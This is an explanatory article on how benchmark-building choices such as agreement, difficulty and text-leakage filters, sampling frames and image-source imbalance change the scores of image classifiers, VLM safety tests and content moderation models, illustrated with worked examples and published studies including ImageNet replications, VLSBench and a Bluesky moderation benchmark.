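An agreement filter discards cases on which labellers differ. SafeAtlas-VL, for example, dropped cases on which its two labelling models disagreed. A difficulty filter keeps only the cases that a chosen reference model gets wrong. Agreement filters usually raise scores and difficulty filters lower them, even though the systems under test stay the same.

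### Dropping disputed cases

Suppose labellers agree on 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 cases and disagree on the other 200. A model that is 95% accurate on the undisputed cases and 60% accurate on the disputed ones gets 760 + 120 = 880 right, or 88%. If the benchmark's makers drop the disputed cases, the model's score rises to 95%. A second model with the same 95% on undisputed cases but 80% on disputed ones would score 92% on the full benchmark, four points ahead of the first, but the two would tie after the disputed cases were dropped.

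The argument for filtering by agreement is that disputed labels are an unreliable standard for scoring a model. If five reviewers split three to two over a photograph of a bleeding boxer, another five might well have voted the other way. The first model's 60% could then mean that it misjudges hard cases, or that it judges them about as well as the reviewers do and the labels are close to arbitrary. The second model's 80% is equally hard to interpret, because the model may only share the reviewers' leanings.

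The argument against dropping disputed cases is that moderation errors are concentrated near the boundary of the policy. In the example, the disputed cases are a fifth of the benchmark but account for 80 of the first model's 120 errors. A platform can't skip such posts, because leaving a post up is also a decision. A second look settles the case if one labeller clicked the wrong button, but more votes won't produce a correct answer if the policy itself has two readings. Scoring the disputed cases separately keeps them in the benchmark without treating their labels as certain.

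An agreement filter also misses many contested cases when there are few labellers. If half of all competent reviewers would call a case a violation, two independent labellers would agree on it half the time, three a quarter of the time, and ten about once in 500. A filter that requires two labellers to agree therefore keeps half of these most contested cases, and their labels are effectively random.

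### How agreement moved scores on ImageNet

The best measurements of this effect come from general image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 object classes. Its makers gathered candidates from Flickr and other search engines, showed them to paid online workers, and kept those that a convincing majority picked as showing the right object.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated this process to test whether models from a decade of research would do equally well on new pictures. At least ten workers judged each new Flickr image, and an image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same candidate pool, each with ten images per class, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

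| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| From images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Scores on the three sets differ by about 14 points, although the images come from the same source and Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it. The order of the models hardly changed. On the matched set, the former leader's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but its rank fell only from first to third. For object recognition, then, requiring more agreement moved all the models' scores together. Moderation systems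 may not behave as uniformly, since they can differ in how they apply the policy as well as in how well they recognize what is in an image.

The models lost nearly 12 points on the matched set, even though its selection frequency was slightly higher than the original's 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the loss to how the workers' agreement had been used.

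Ten votes are a noisy estimate of how many people in general would select an image. ImageNet's makers had already discarded their unclear pictures, but the new pool still contained many. A new picture with eight votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be an unclear one that had received more votes than it usually would. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. A few will land heads all ten times, but someone who picks those to match a set of two-headed coins still has fair coins.

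They also give a simplified model of the effect. If n workers judge each image, the new set is a mixture, and the part that truly matches the original is

matching share = n ÷ (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how agreement is distributed in the pool. The rest of the set is no clearer than the pool as a whole. With α = β = 2, the values in their illustration, ten workers give a matching share of 71%, and 40 workers give 91%.

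Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The original images averaged 85.2%, while the replication images, which were meant to match them, averaged 80.7%, so the replication was harder. After they corrected for the remaining noise, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Changes in what workers accept as a good example of a class could explain some of the rest.

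Moderation benchmarks rarely have even ten labellers per case. In the same simplified model, three labellers would give a matching share of only 43%. If a team refreshes an old benchmark with new posts and uses three labellers to match the old level of agreement, it could make the test harder without noticing and wrongly conclude that systems had become worse.

### Keeping what a reference model gets wrong

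Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. The table shows their accuracy under different filters.

| Cases kept | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| A's errors | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| B's errors | 200 | 50% | 0% |
| Errors of either model | 300 | 33% | 33% |
| Errors of both models | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Two equally accurate models can get very different scores if only one of them was used to filter the cases. If models A and B each err on 200 of 1,000 cases and only A's errors are kept, A scores zero, while B's score depends on how many of those errors it shares. A less accurate model can even outscore B. A third model that errs on 300 of the 1,000 cases but shares only 60 errors with A scores 70% on the kept cases, which beats B if B shares more than 60.

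Supporters of difficulty filters reply that easy test sets no longer separate strong models. If every model gets the same 900 of 1,000 cases right, a 20-point gap on the remaining 100 is only two points overall. Removing the cases that every model gets right widens the gap again and can't change the models' ranking, because each model loses the same number of correct answers.

*MMGist* (2026), a general benchmark that combines 18 older ones, uses a looser version of this rule. Twelve models answered each question eight times, and the filter removed questions with an average accuracy above 90%, which cut the set from 13,785 questions to 8,831. Among the sources, CountBench lost 74% of its remaining questions and ZeroBench lost none. An average can hide one model's failure. If eleven models always answer a question correctly and the twelfth never does, the average is 91.7% and the filter removes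 the question. In a moderation benchmark, the removed question could be the only one that shows a particular system passing an obviously violent image.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a well-known test set of this kind, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier should easily tell apart, such as a Persian cat and a candle, and downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They removed a picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

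Hendrycks and colleagues let each pair of confused classes appear at most 15 times in the shortlist, so that one mistake would not fill the set. People then picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and 80 entered the final set, which has 7,500 images across all classes.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A pictures correctly. The larger ResNet-152 reached 6.1%, and DeiT-base, which has a different architecture, reached 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The pictures were therefore hard for many models besides the one used to select them. They also exposed recognisable errors, such as labelling a picture "hummingbird" because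 it contained a feeder.

The filter had removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, mostly because ResNet-50 did too well on them, so 2.17% is not an estimate of how often it recognises a dragonfly. The scores also do not show how much better DeiT-base is. Part of its lead may come from sharing fewer errors with the reference model, and another part from its training method, since one technique in that method also raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

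### Criticism of adversarially filtered test sets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the influence of the reference model by filtering four language test sets with 18 different models in turn, using an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite takes the reference model's vectors for the examples, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, and removes the test examples that enough of these classifiers get right. It repeats this until a round removes few examples.

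Filtering with a stronger reference model produced a harder set. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is not far above chance. The ranking also changed with the choice of reference model. When a model's own pretrained version had done the filtering, the model lost several places unless it was among the very weakest, and no model gained any. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty in test sets that people had written to fool a particular model.

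Some of the instability is expected, because a few lucky answers can reorder the models when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. This weakens the charge of unfairness, but it also means that the harder set no longer reliably separated strong models, which was its purpose.

AFLite also raised the share of examples with disputed labels. The examples it kept had lower agreement among their five human labellers, and agreement fell further with stronger reference models. In the earlier invented benchmark, for example, disputed cases made up 20% of the full set but would make up 67% (80 of 120) if its makers kept only the first model's errors. Phang and colleagues suggest scoring models against the whole distribution of human answers in such cases. Filtering with several models would reduce the penalty for any one of them but would leave the disputed labels in.

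Hard subsets don't always change model rankings much. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 18,700 questions that require a model to combine several images, then took 400 of those that open models found hardest. The rankings of 58 open models on the subset and the full set had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Two differences from AFLite may explain this. Cho and colleagues used more than one model to find the hard questions, and people checked each selected question against its images and answer. The strongest commercial model scored only 68% on the subset, which leaves room to tell good models apart.

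### Removing cases that the text gives away

A third kind of filter removes cases that a system can solve without looking at the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, studied this problem in tests of VLM assistants, which score whether a model answers a harmful request safely. An example is a picture of gambling with a question that mentions an "online gambling site". They call it leakage when a safety judge J calls a text T and image I unsafe together and reaches the same verdict on the text alone:

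J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

With Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge, nearly all the harmful pairs in four older test sets leaked, meaning they were also classified as harmful from the text alone. In VLSafe, one of the four, the judge classified 91.35% of pairs as harmful with the image and 91.08% without it. The largest gap between these two rates in any of the sets was 0.91 percentage points. A judge that ignored images would produce the same result, so this test isn't sufficient on its own.

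To make a test without leakage, Hu and colleagues rewrote the text as well as filtering it:

- GPT-4o wrote harmful questions and matching image descriptions, and a VLM wrote harmful questions about existing images, some of them from UnsafeBench.
- GPT-4o reworded each question to sound harmless. It then discarded questions that still gave the harm away or had lost their meaning.
- An image generator drew the descriptions, and a VLM checked each picture and ordered another attempt if it didn't fit.
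- GPT-4o removed pairs that were mismatched or safe, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

One of the 2,241 finished pairs combines an image of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results "with this equipment". The table gives the share of safe answers (refusals or answers with a suitable warning) on two older sets and on VLSBench.

| Model and extra safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench |
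|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, images and text | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, images and text | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

The drop from the older sets to VLSBench can't be attributed to any single change, because the questions, the images and the judging model all changed. Comparisons within a column are more reliable. On the older sets, training on text alone worked about as well as training with images, which supports the claim that the text revealed the answer. On VLSBench, training with images beat text-only training by 7 points for LLaVA and 11 for Qwen2-VL. Commercial models also did badly on VLSBench, with 21.4% for GPT-4o and 49.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

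VLSBench doesn't measure over-flagging, however, because its safe pairs were removed. A model that added a warning to every answer would score 100%. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) describes MMSafeAware, a benchmark that tests for both missed harms and over-flagging. Some of its pairs look harmless in each part but are unsafe together, and others look unsafe in one part but are safe together. Three annotators judged the image alone, the text alone and the pair, and 4.7% of pairs were removed by majority vote. This filter removes pairs that don't fit the intended design, without requiring all three annotators to agree.

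The form of a question can also change scores on other safety tests. *MSTS* (2025) compares prompts that need an image with text-only versions that put the harm into words. MiniCPM-2.6, an open VLM, answered unsafely in 7.3% of cases with the image and 2.5% with text alone, while GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% in both. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) deliberately keeps image information out of the text and reports that performance fell without the image, most of all on unsafe cases.

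A better score without the image doesn't prove leakage. On 200 VLSBench pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers 16.0% of the time with the image and 29.5% without it, mainly because refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. The model may have refused because the questions were about a picture it couldn't see. This is another reason to be cautious about RuleSafe-VL's higher text-only scores.

A direct before-and-after comparison is available only outside safety. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) applies three filters to questions about traffic videos and tests LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM that had no part in the filtering. Its accuracy was 45.5% on the unfiltered questions and 37.8%, 31.8% or 23.5% on the filtered ones, depending on the filter. Although all three filters target questions that a model can answer without properly using the video, the resulting scores differed by up to 14 points.

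Such filters differ largely in how they treat lucky guesses. A model that can't see the image still gets a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing. *MMGist* therefore removes a yes-or-no question only if five models average more than 80% accuracy without the image. For other questions, the threshold is 50%. Even so, this step removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the pool.

If a moderation benchmark dropped every case judged correctly from the text alone, the remaining cases would be those where the text points to the wrong answer, so a system could score well by doing the opposite of what the text suggests. The filter would also remove written threats and slurs, which a platform has to catch with or without a picture. And it would keep posts that can be judged from the image alone. Cho and colleagues found that, among questions meant to require several images, a single image was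 enough for 21.2% and the text for another 3.0%.

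## How much does a model's score depend on how posts were sampled?

Scores can also vary widely without filtering for agreement or difficulty. With the same instructions and policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60 on one set of Bluesky posts and 0.92 on another. The two sets had different sampling frames. A sampling frame is the list or stream from which a benchmark's makers draw items, such as all posts or only flagged ones.

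These scores come from ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. They drew about 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four ways, and the same team labelled all of them under one policy. The effect of sampling is therefore much easier to see than in a comparison of benchmarks from different platforms.

### The four sets

Bluesky publishes a stream of all new posts and another of the labels that its moderation service attaches to them. From March to December 2025, Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts, of which 11.9 million had a label. They assembled four sets:

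- The random set has 1,000 posts, with an equal number from each month. It is the only set whose share of violations says anything about Bluesky as a whole.
- The flagged set has 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels. Four of these concern sexual content or nudity, and the others are self-harm, graphic media, intolerance, rudeness and threats.
- The lookalike set has one unlabelled post for each of the flagged posts, although the published version contains only 988. An embedding model turned each post's text and image into a single vector, and a search of 40 million random posts found the closest match without a Bluesky label. The search covered only text posts and posts with a single image.
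- The organisations set has 1,000 posts from 194 verified accounts of news media, scientific and academic bodies, governments and NGOs. Before drawing it, the makers removed every post that had a Bluesky label.

The contents of the flagged set depend on how Bluesky finds violations. According to its *2025 Transparency Report* (Bluesky, 2026), Bluesky sends every uploaded image and video to the commercial classifier Hive, whose verdicts automatically produce the labels for sexual content, graphic media and self-harm. Moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats by hand, usually after a user has reported the post. The flagged set therefore mixes images that Hive recognised with text that users reported.

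Two of the researchers labelled every post independently. They marked a post as unsafe if it matched one of Bluesky's label definitions or otherwise broke the policy. This broad definition includes artistic nudes and crude insults that Bluesky leaves up with a label. The two labellers first tried the definitions on 100 posts and wrote shared rules for difficult cases. A third researcher settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813.

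| Set | Judged unsafe | Posts on which the two labellers first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 |
| Flagged | 83.7% | 163 |
| Lookalikes | 34.6% | 120 |
| Organisations | 0% | 0 |

The labellers disagreed about 31 posts in the random set, more than the 27 finally judged unsafe. They settled 21 by discussion, and the third researcher decided the other ten. If five of the 31 had been judged unsafe instead of safe, the prevalence of unsafe posts would have been 3.2% rather than 2.7%.

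### One model, three scores

The table shows F1 on the three sets that contain violations. All the models had Bluesky's policy in their prompt. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open VLMs, while Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4 are specialised safety models. The last row gives the calculated F1 for a system that flags every post.

| System | Random | Flagged | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
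| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Shieldstral | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Flagging every post | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The four general VLMs all score 0.92 on the flagged set, close to the score of a system that flags everything. On random posts, their scores differ by up to 19 points.

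The models' ranking also changes with how posts were sampled. Shieldstral is far ahead of Llama Guard 4 on flagged posts but behind it on random ones, where Shieldstral flagged 34% of all posts. GPT-5.6 is slightly better than Qwen3.5 on lookalikes and clearly worse on random posts. A platform that chose a model by its score on flagged posts could end up putting a third of its users' posts behind a warning.

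Only the random set tests Bluesky's own system fairly, because the way the other sets were made fixed some of its scores. Every post in the flagged set has a Bluesky label, so the system's recall there has to be 1.00, and its precision is just the share of posts that the labellers judged unsafe. No post in the lookalike set has a label, so the system's F1 there has to be 0. Bluesky has no false positives in the organisations set because the makers removed all the posts it had labelled.

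Scores on the flagged set can also fail to show that a change has made a system worse. Majumdar and colleagues gave models examples of past moderation decisions instead of a detailed policy. When the examples were typical of each label, the average false positive rate of ten models on random posts was 13.6%. When the examples were the ones most similar to the post under review, it rose to 28.7%, mostly because models labelled harmless posts as rude. Over-flagging on this scale makes a system unusable on a real platform, but it has little effect on the score when five posts in six are violations, as in the flagged set.

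### Working backwards to the false positive rate

Precision depends on three quantities: the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. In a set of N posts, Nπ are violations, and the system catches Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) posts are harmless, and the system wrongly flags N(1 − π)f of those. Precision divides the first count by the sum of both, so N cancels out:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

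Majumdar and colleagues report prevalence, precision and recall for each set but not Gemini's false positive rate. Solving the formula for f recovers it, with P for precision:

f = r × π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − P) ÷ P

| Set | Prevalence | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall | False positive rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | about 1.5% |
| Lookalikes | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | about 11.5% |
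| Flagged | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | about 68% |

The last column is calculated from rounded figures. The value for flagged posts is the least certain because a small change in precision changes it a lot. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from 64% to 72%. It would be about 65% if the prevalence among the posts the models scored was 83%, as Bluesky's reported precision of 0.83 suggests. The three rates remain far apart under any plausible rounding.

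Prevalence explains only part of the change in Gemini's score. If Gemini had kept its recall and false positive rate from the random set, its precision on the flagged set, where 83.7% of posts are violations, would have been about 99.6%, and its F1 about 0.80. Its actual precision was 88%, because the harmless posts in the flagged set are much harder to recognise as harmless. Its F1 was still above 0.80, because the violations there are easier to catch.

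Balanced accuracy also depends on how posts were sampled, because it is independent of prevalence only while recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Gemini's balanced accuracy is about 0.83 on random posts, 0.88 on lookalikes and 0.65 on flagged posts, even though its F1 is highest on the flagged posts.

It would also be a mistake to estimate a model's precision on a platform by combining its error rates on flagged posts with the platform's real prevalence. For Gemini, this method predicts a precision below 4% at a prevalence of 2.7%, but its measured precision on random posts was 55%.

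### The harmless posts among the flagged ones

The flagged set contains 163 harmless posts. Hive or a Bluesky moderator had given each one a label that the researchers disagreed with. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, an audit by several of the same researchers, looked more closely at what appears to be the same sample. The harmless images included film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembled self-injury.

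But most of the 163 posts don't test image recognition. Bluesky's precision on each label shows where they come from:

| Bluesky's label | Posts in the sample | Precision | Judged harmless (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 112 | 0.509 | 55 |
| Intolerant | 111 | 0.667 | 37 |
| Graphic media | 111 | 0.802 | 22 |
| Sexual | 111 | 0.856 | 16 |
| Threat | 111 | 0.892 | 12 |
| Self-harm | 111 | 0.919 | 9 |
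| Nudity | 111 | 0.937 | 7 |
| Sexual art | 111 | 0.955 | 5 |
| Pornography | 111 | 1.000 | 0 |

Rudeness, intolerance and threats account for 104 of the 163 posts. Most posts with these labels are replies, including 109 of the 112 labelled rude. The researchers judged each post without the conversation around it, but Bluesky's moderators may well have read that conversation. When Gemini flagged such a post, it could have made a mistake, or it could have agreed with a moderator who had more context than the researchers. Some of the 68% is therefore probably disagreement over labels, although the published figures don't show how much.

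Spreading the set evenly over nine labels also changed its make-up. Pornography accounts for about 71% of the posts with these labels that the audit collected for 2025, but only 11% of the sample. Threats account for about 0.1% of those posts and also make up 11% of the sample. Based on the precision figures in the table, about 95% of the flagged posts would have been violations, instead of 83.7%, if the makers had drawn them in proportion to how often Bluesky uses each label. The balanced set is better for comparing systems on rare labels, though a proportional one would better show how often Bluesky's labels are right.

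### What lookalikes can't find

About 35% of the posts in the lookalike set are violations that Bluesky didn't label, compared with 2.1% of the random posts, so the set is an efficient way to collect such violations. The 35% isn't Bluesky's miss rate, because the lookalike posts were deliberately sought where misses were likely.

The search for lookalikes started from content that Bluesky had flagged, so it mostly finds misses that resemble what Bluesky already catches. If Bluesky catches some insults against a group, the search will find similar insults that Bluesky missed. It will find a new hate symbol only by accident, as will the description matching in SafeAtlas-VL. It can't find videos or posts with several images. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that other search methods might find other misses.

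A related experiment in the audit shows how sampling can affect conclusions about why a system fails. For each of 336 flagged single-image posts, the researchers found the closest unlabelled post. A copy of Bluesky's automatic rules flagged 47 of these matches, and the researchers judged 36 of the other 289 to be unsafe. In 22 of the 36, Hive had given a relevant category a fairly high score, just below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had given a high score to a category that Bluesky's rules don't use.

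Hive had therefore given each of the 36 images an elevated score in at least one category. The search looked for images resembling those Hive had caught before, which are the ones Hive is most likely to score highly, so it may overstate how much of the problem lies in Bluesky's rules. Harmful images with low scores in every category would be hard to find this way, and there could be many of them. The experiment gives good reasons to change particular thresholds and rules, but it can't show what share of all missed images those changes would catch.

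### Does the organisations set contain any images?

When given Bluesky's full policy, none of the four general VLMs flagged any posts from the organisations set. However, a dataset card titled *ModerationBench*, from an account called usermodbench, lists no media files for that set, compared with 978 for the flagged set, 654 for the lookalikes and 320 for the random posts. The models may therefore have seen only text, in which case the result doesn't show whether they would wrongly flag a photograph.

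The paper suggests that the zero is a gap in that upload. Majumdar and colleagues describe all four sets as posts with text and possibly several images. In their appendix, they report removing labelled posts and quote posts from the organisations' accounts, but they don't mention removing posts with media. The more detailed card, also titled *ModerationBench*, gives the makers' contact addresses and says that the download includes every image and video the posts refer to. It doesn't count the files for each set, so it can't settle the question.

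The published percentages suggest indirectly that the organisations set contains images. Shieldstral flagged 7.25% of its posts and Llama Guard 4 flagged 4.46%, which match 70 and 43 posts out of 965, not out of 1,000. The makers didn't test the models on video, so the 35 missing posts were probably videos. If so, the set includes media, and most likely images too, but someone with access to the files would need to count them to confirm this.

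Even with images, the organisations' posts would be an easy test of over-flagging, because institutions rarely post swimwear selfies or crude jokes. Shieldstral flagged 7% of them, compared with about 33% of the harmless posts in the random set. Before sampling, the makers also removed any news agency's war photograph that had a graphic-media label, although such a photograph would have been one of the most useful cases.

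### Bluesky's recall on random posts

The two studies report different values for Bluesky's recall on random posts. Majumdar and colleagues say that Bluesky flagged 0.6% of the posts, which is six. All six were among the 27 violations, which gives a recall of 0.22, the same as in the audit. But the results table in Majumdar and colleagues' paper lists 0.12.

Video is again the likely explanation. The percentages in that table fit 988 posts with 24 violations, of which Bluesky caught three, for a recall of 0.125. If so, Bluesky must have caught all three of the violations that dropped out. The benchmark paper's F1 of 0.22 matches the audit's recall of 0.22 only by coincidence.

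A random set of this size contains so little evidence that three posts can nearly halve the recall. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 27 is about 11% to 41%. Gemini's recall of 0.67 is probably 16 out of 24, which has an interval of about 47% to 82%.

Bluesky labelled about 1% of posts in the whole collection, so a random sample of 1,000 should contain about ten labelled posts. This sample had only six, which could easily be chance. If about ten in every 1,000 posts are labelled violations and, as in the sample, another 21 are unlabelled violations, Bluesky's recall is about 10 ÷ 31, or 0.32. This rough estimate assumes that nearly all the labels are correct, in line with the 95% calculated above. At that recall, Bluesky would still miss about two thirds of violations, but 0.32 is much better than 0.12.

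There is even less evidence on images. Only ten of the 27 violations were of kinds that Bluesky labels automatically, mainly based on pictures and video. Its automatic labelling caught six of these ten and none of the other 17. Without the three videos, a model's recall on such content depends on about seven posts. Testing a system on 100 such posts would require labelling roughly 10,000 random posts.

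## Does a model's performance carry over to images from another source?

All of ModerationBench's posts come from one social network. Other benchmarks combine web photographs, generated images and memes from several places, and a model that does well on one kind may do badly on another. The model may also have learned to recognise an image's source instead of what makes the image harmful.

### A perfect score without any notion of harm

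A hypothetical benchmark has 500 unsafe images, all made by an image generator, and 500 safe images, all photographs. A program that flags every generated image as unsafe would score 100% without assessing harm, and it would also flag a generated picture of a teapot. If each source instead supplied 250 safe and 250 unsafe images, the same program would flag half of the unsafe images and half of the safe ones, so its accuracy would fall to 50%.

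Most real benchmarks lie somewhere in between. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, the program's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ × (1 + share of unsafe images that are generated − share of safe images that are generated)

If 70% of the unsafe images and 40% of the safe ones are generated, the program scores 65%, which is 15 points better than guessing.

Real detectors of generated images make mistakes. *Yuvion VL* (2026) reports a Macro-F1 of 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on this task, in a test run by Yuvion VL's developers. A detector that correctly classifies 75% of each kind of image would score 75% on the first invented benchmark, which is still far too high for a program that can't recognise harm.

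A model can learn this shortcut if its training images have the same lopsided mix, because the source then predicts the label as well as the harm does and may be easier to recognise. A lopsided test set doesn't cause the fault, but it hides it:

| What the model has learned | Each source supplies one label | Each source supplies both labels equally |
|---|---|---|
| To detect generated images | 100% | 50% |
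| To recognise harm | 100% | 100% |

A general VLM that has never trained on labels tied to a source has had little chance to learn which source goes with which label. Its 100% on the lopsided set might therefore come from judging the content of the images, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

### Naming the dataset an image came from

The shortcut is possible only if a model can recognise an image's source. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this by training classifiers to name the dataset each image came from, using 1,000 images from each of 12 object recognition datasets. The classifiers used simple descriptions of each image, such as a tiny thumbnail or the directions of its edges. The best one named the right dataset for 39% of new images, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

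Some of this is unsurprising, since one dataset may have more street scenes and another more landscapes. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from the five datasets that marked where the cars were. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet had more racing cars.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger collections whose makers had intended them to be varied: Flickr photographs (YFCC), captioned images from around the web (CC), and captioned images from Common Crawl (DataComp). After training on a million images from each, a neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

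To rule out memorisation, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. Networks could memorise small training sets perfectly, but on new images they did no better than chance. Liu and He also blurred the images, added noise and shrank them. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, a network got 68.4% right on the original three collections.

Collections with a common origin are harder to tell apart. Liu and He tested 20 combinations of three datasets, and accuracy was lowest (62.8%) for CC, DataComp and LAION, the last two of which both come from Common Crawl. If a benchmark takes its violations from one web collection and its permitted images from another, the differences between the collections could give a strong clue to the label, and human reviewers would hardly notice it.

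#### Content or traces of processing

Researchers disagree about what gives the source away. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, argue that the collections differ in content. They reduced the images from the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance: 33.3%) |
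|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 71.0–73.2% |
| A long caption written by a VLM | 66.1% |
| A short caption written by a VLM | 63.8% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people and is darker overall, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the networks' accuracy at identifying an image's source to image size. The collections have different typical resolutions, so scaling every image to the same size leaves slightly different traces. They gave three trained networks 1,000 artificial textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They also shrank and enlarged each image, subtracted the original, and trained networks on the difference. These networks identified the source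 of 88% to 89% of images, slightly more than networks trained on the originals. However, the difference includes the outlines of objects, so this result may partly reflect content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then used DINOv2 to sort the images into three groups without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ little in content. But this method finds the strongest divisions among the images, which may well be between subjects, such as animals and landscapes, rather than between datasets. When they trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's vectors with the dataset labels, it identified the correct dataset for 66.9% of images.

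Both explanations are probably partly right. A written caption contains no traces of resizing, so the caption results are good evidence of differences in content. The artificial textures, however, have no content beyond their patterns. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 study by Model and Shamir that detected dataset bias even from small patches of seemingly blank background.

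These experiments show that models can learn to recognise an image's source, but none of them tested moderation. Whether a moderation model uses that information depends on its training.

### Web images and generated images in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to compare moderation systems on web images from LAION-5B and generated images from Lexica. They searched both sources with the same keywords and labelled all the images by the same definitions. The benchmark has 5,060 images from LAION-5B and 5,086 from Lexica. In a second round of labelling, they assigned each unsafe image to the category it mainly violated.

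Qu and colleagues tested five small classifiers and three VLMs. They gave each VLM three different prompts per image, took the majority answer, and counted a refusal as "unsafe". The table shows F1 for two categories, with dashes where a classifier doesn't cover the category.

| System | Training images | Sexual, web | Sexual, generated | Violent, web | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
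| NudeNet | Real | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – |
| LAION's classifier | Real | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Not stated | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | General VLM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| InstructBLIP | General VLM | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4V | General VLM | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

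The small classifiers mostly did better on the kind of image they had trained on. NudeNet, LAION's classifier and Q16 lost 5 to 11 points on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which had trained on 800 generated images, gained 12 points in one category and 29 in the other. The VLMs followed no common pattern. GPT-4V scored 0.71 overall on both sources, though changing only the prompt could move its overall F1 from 0.61 to 0.71.

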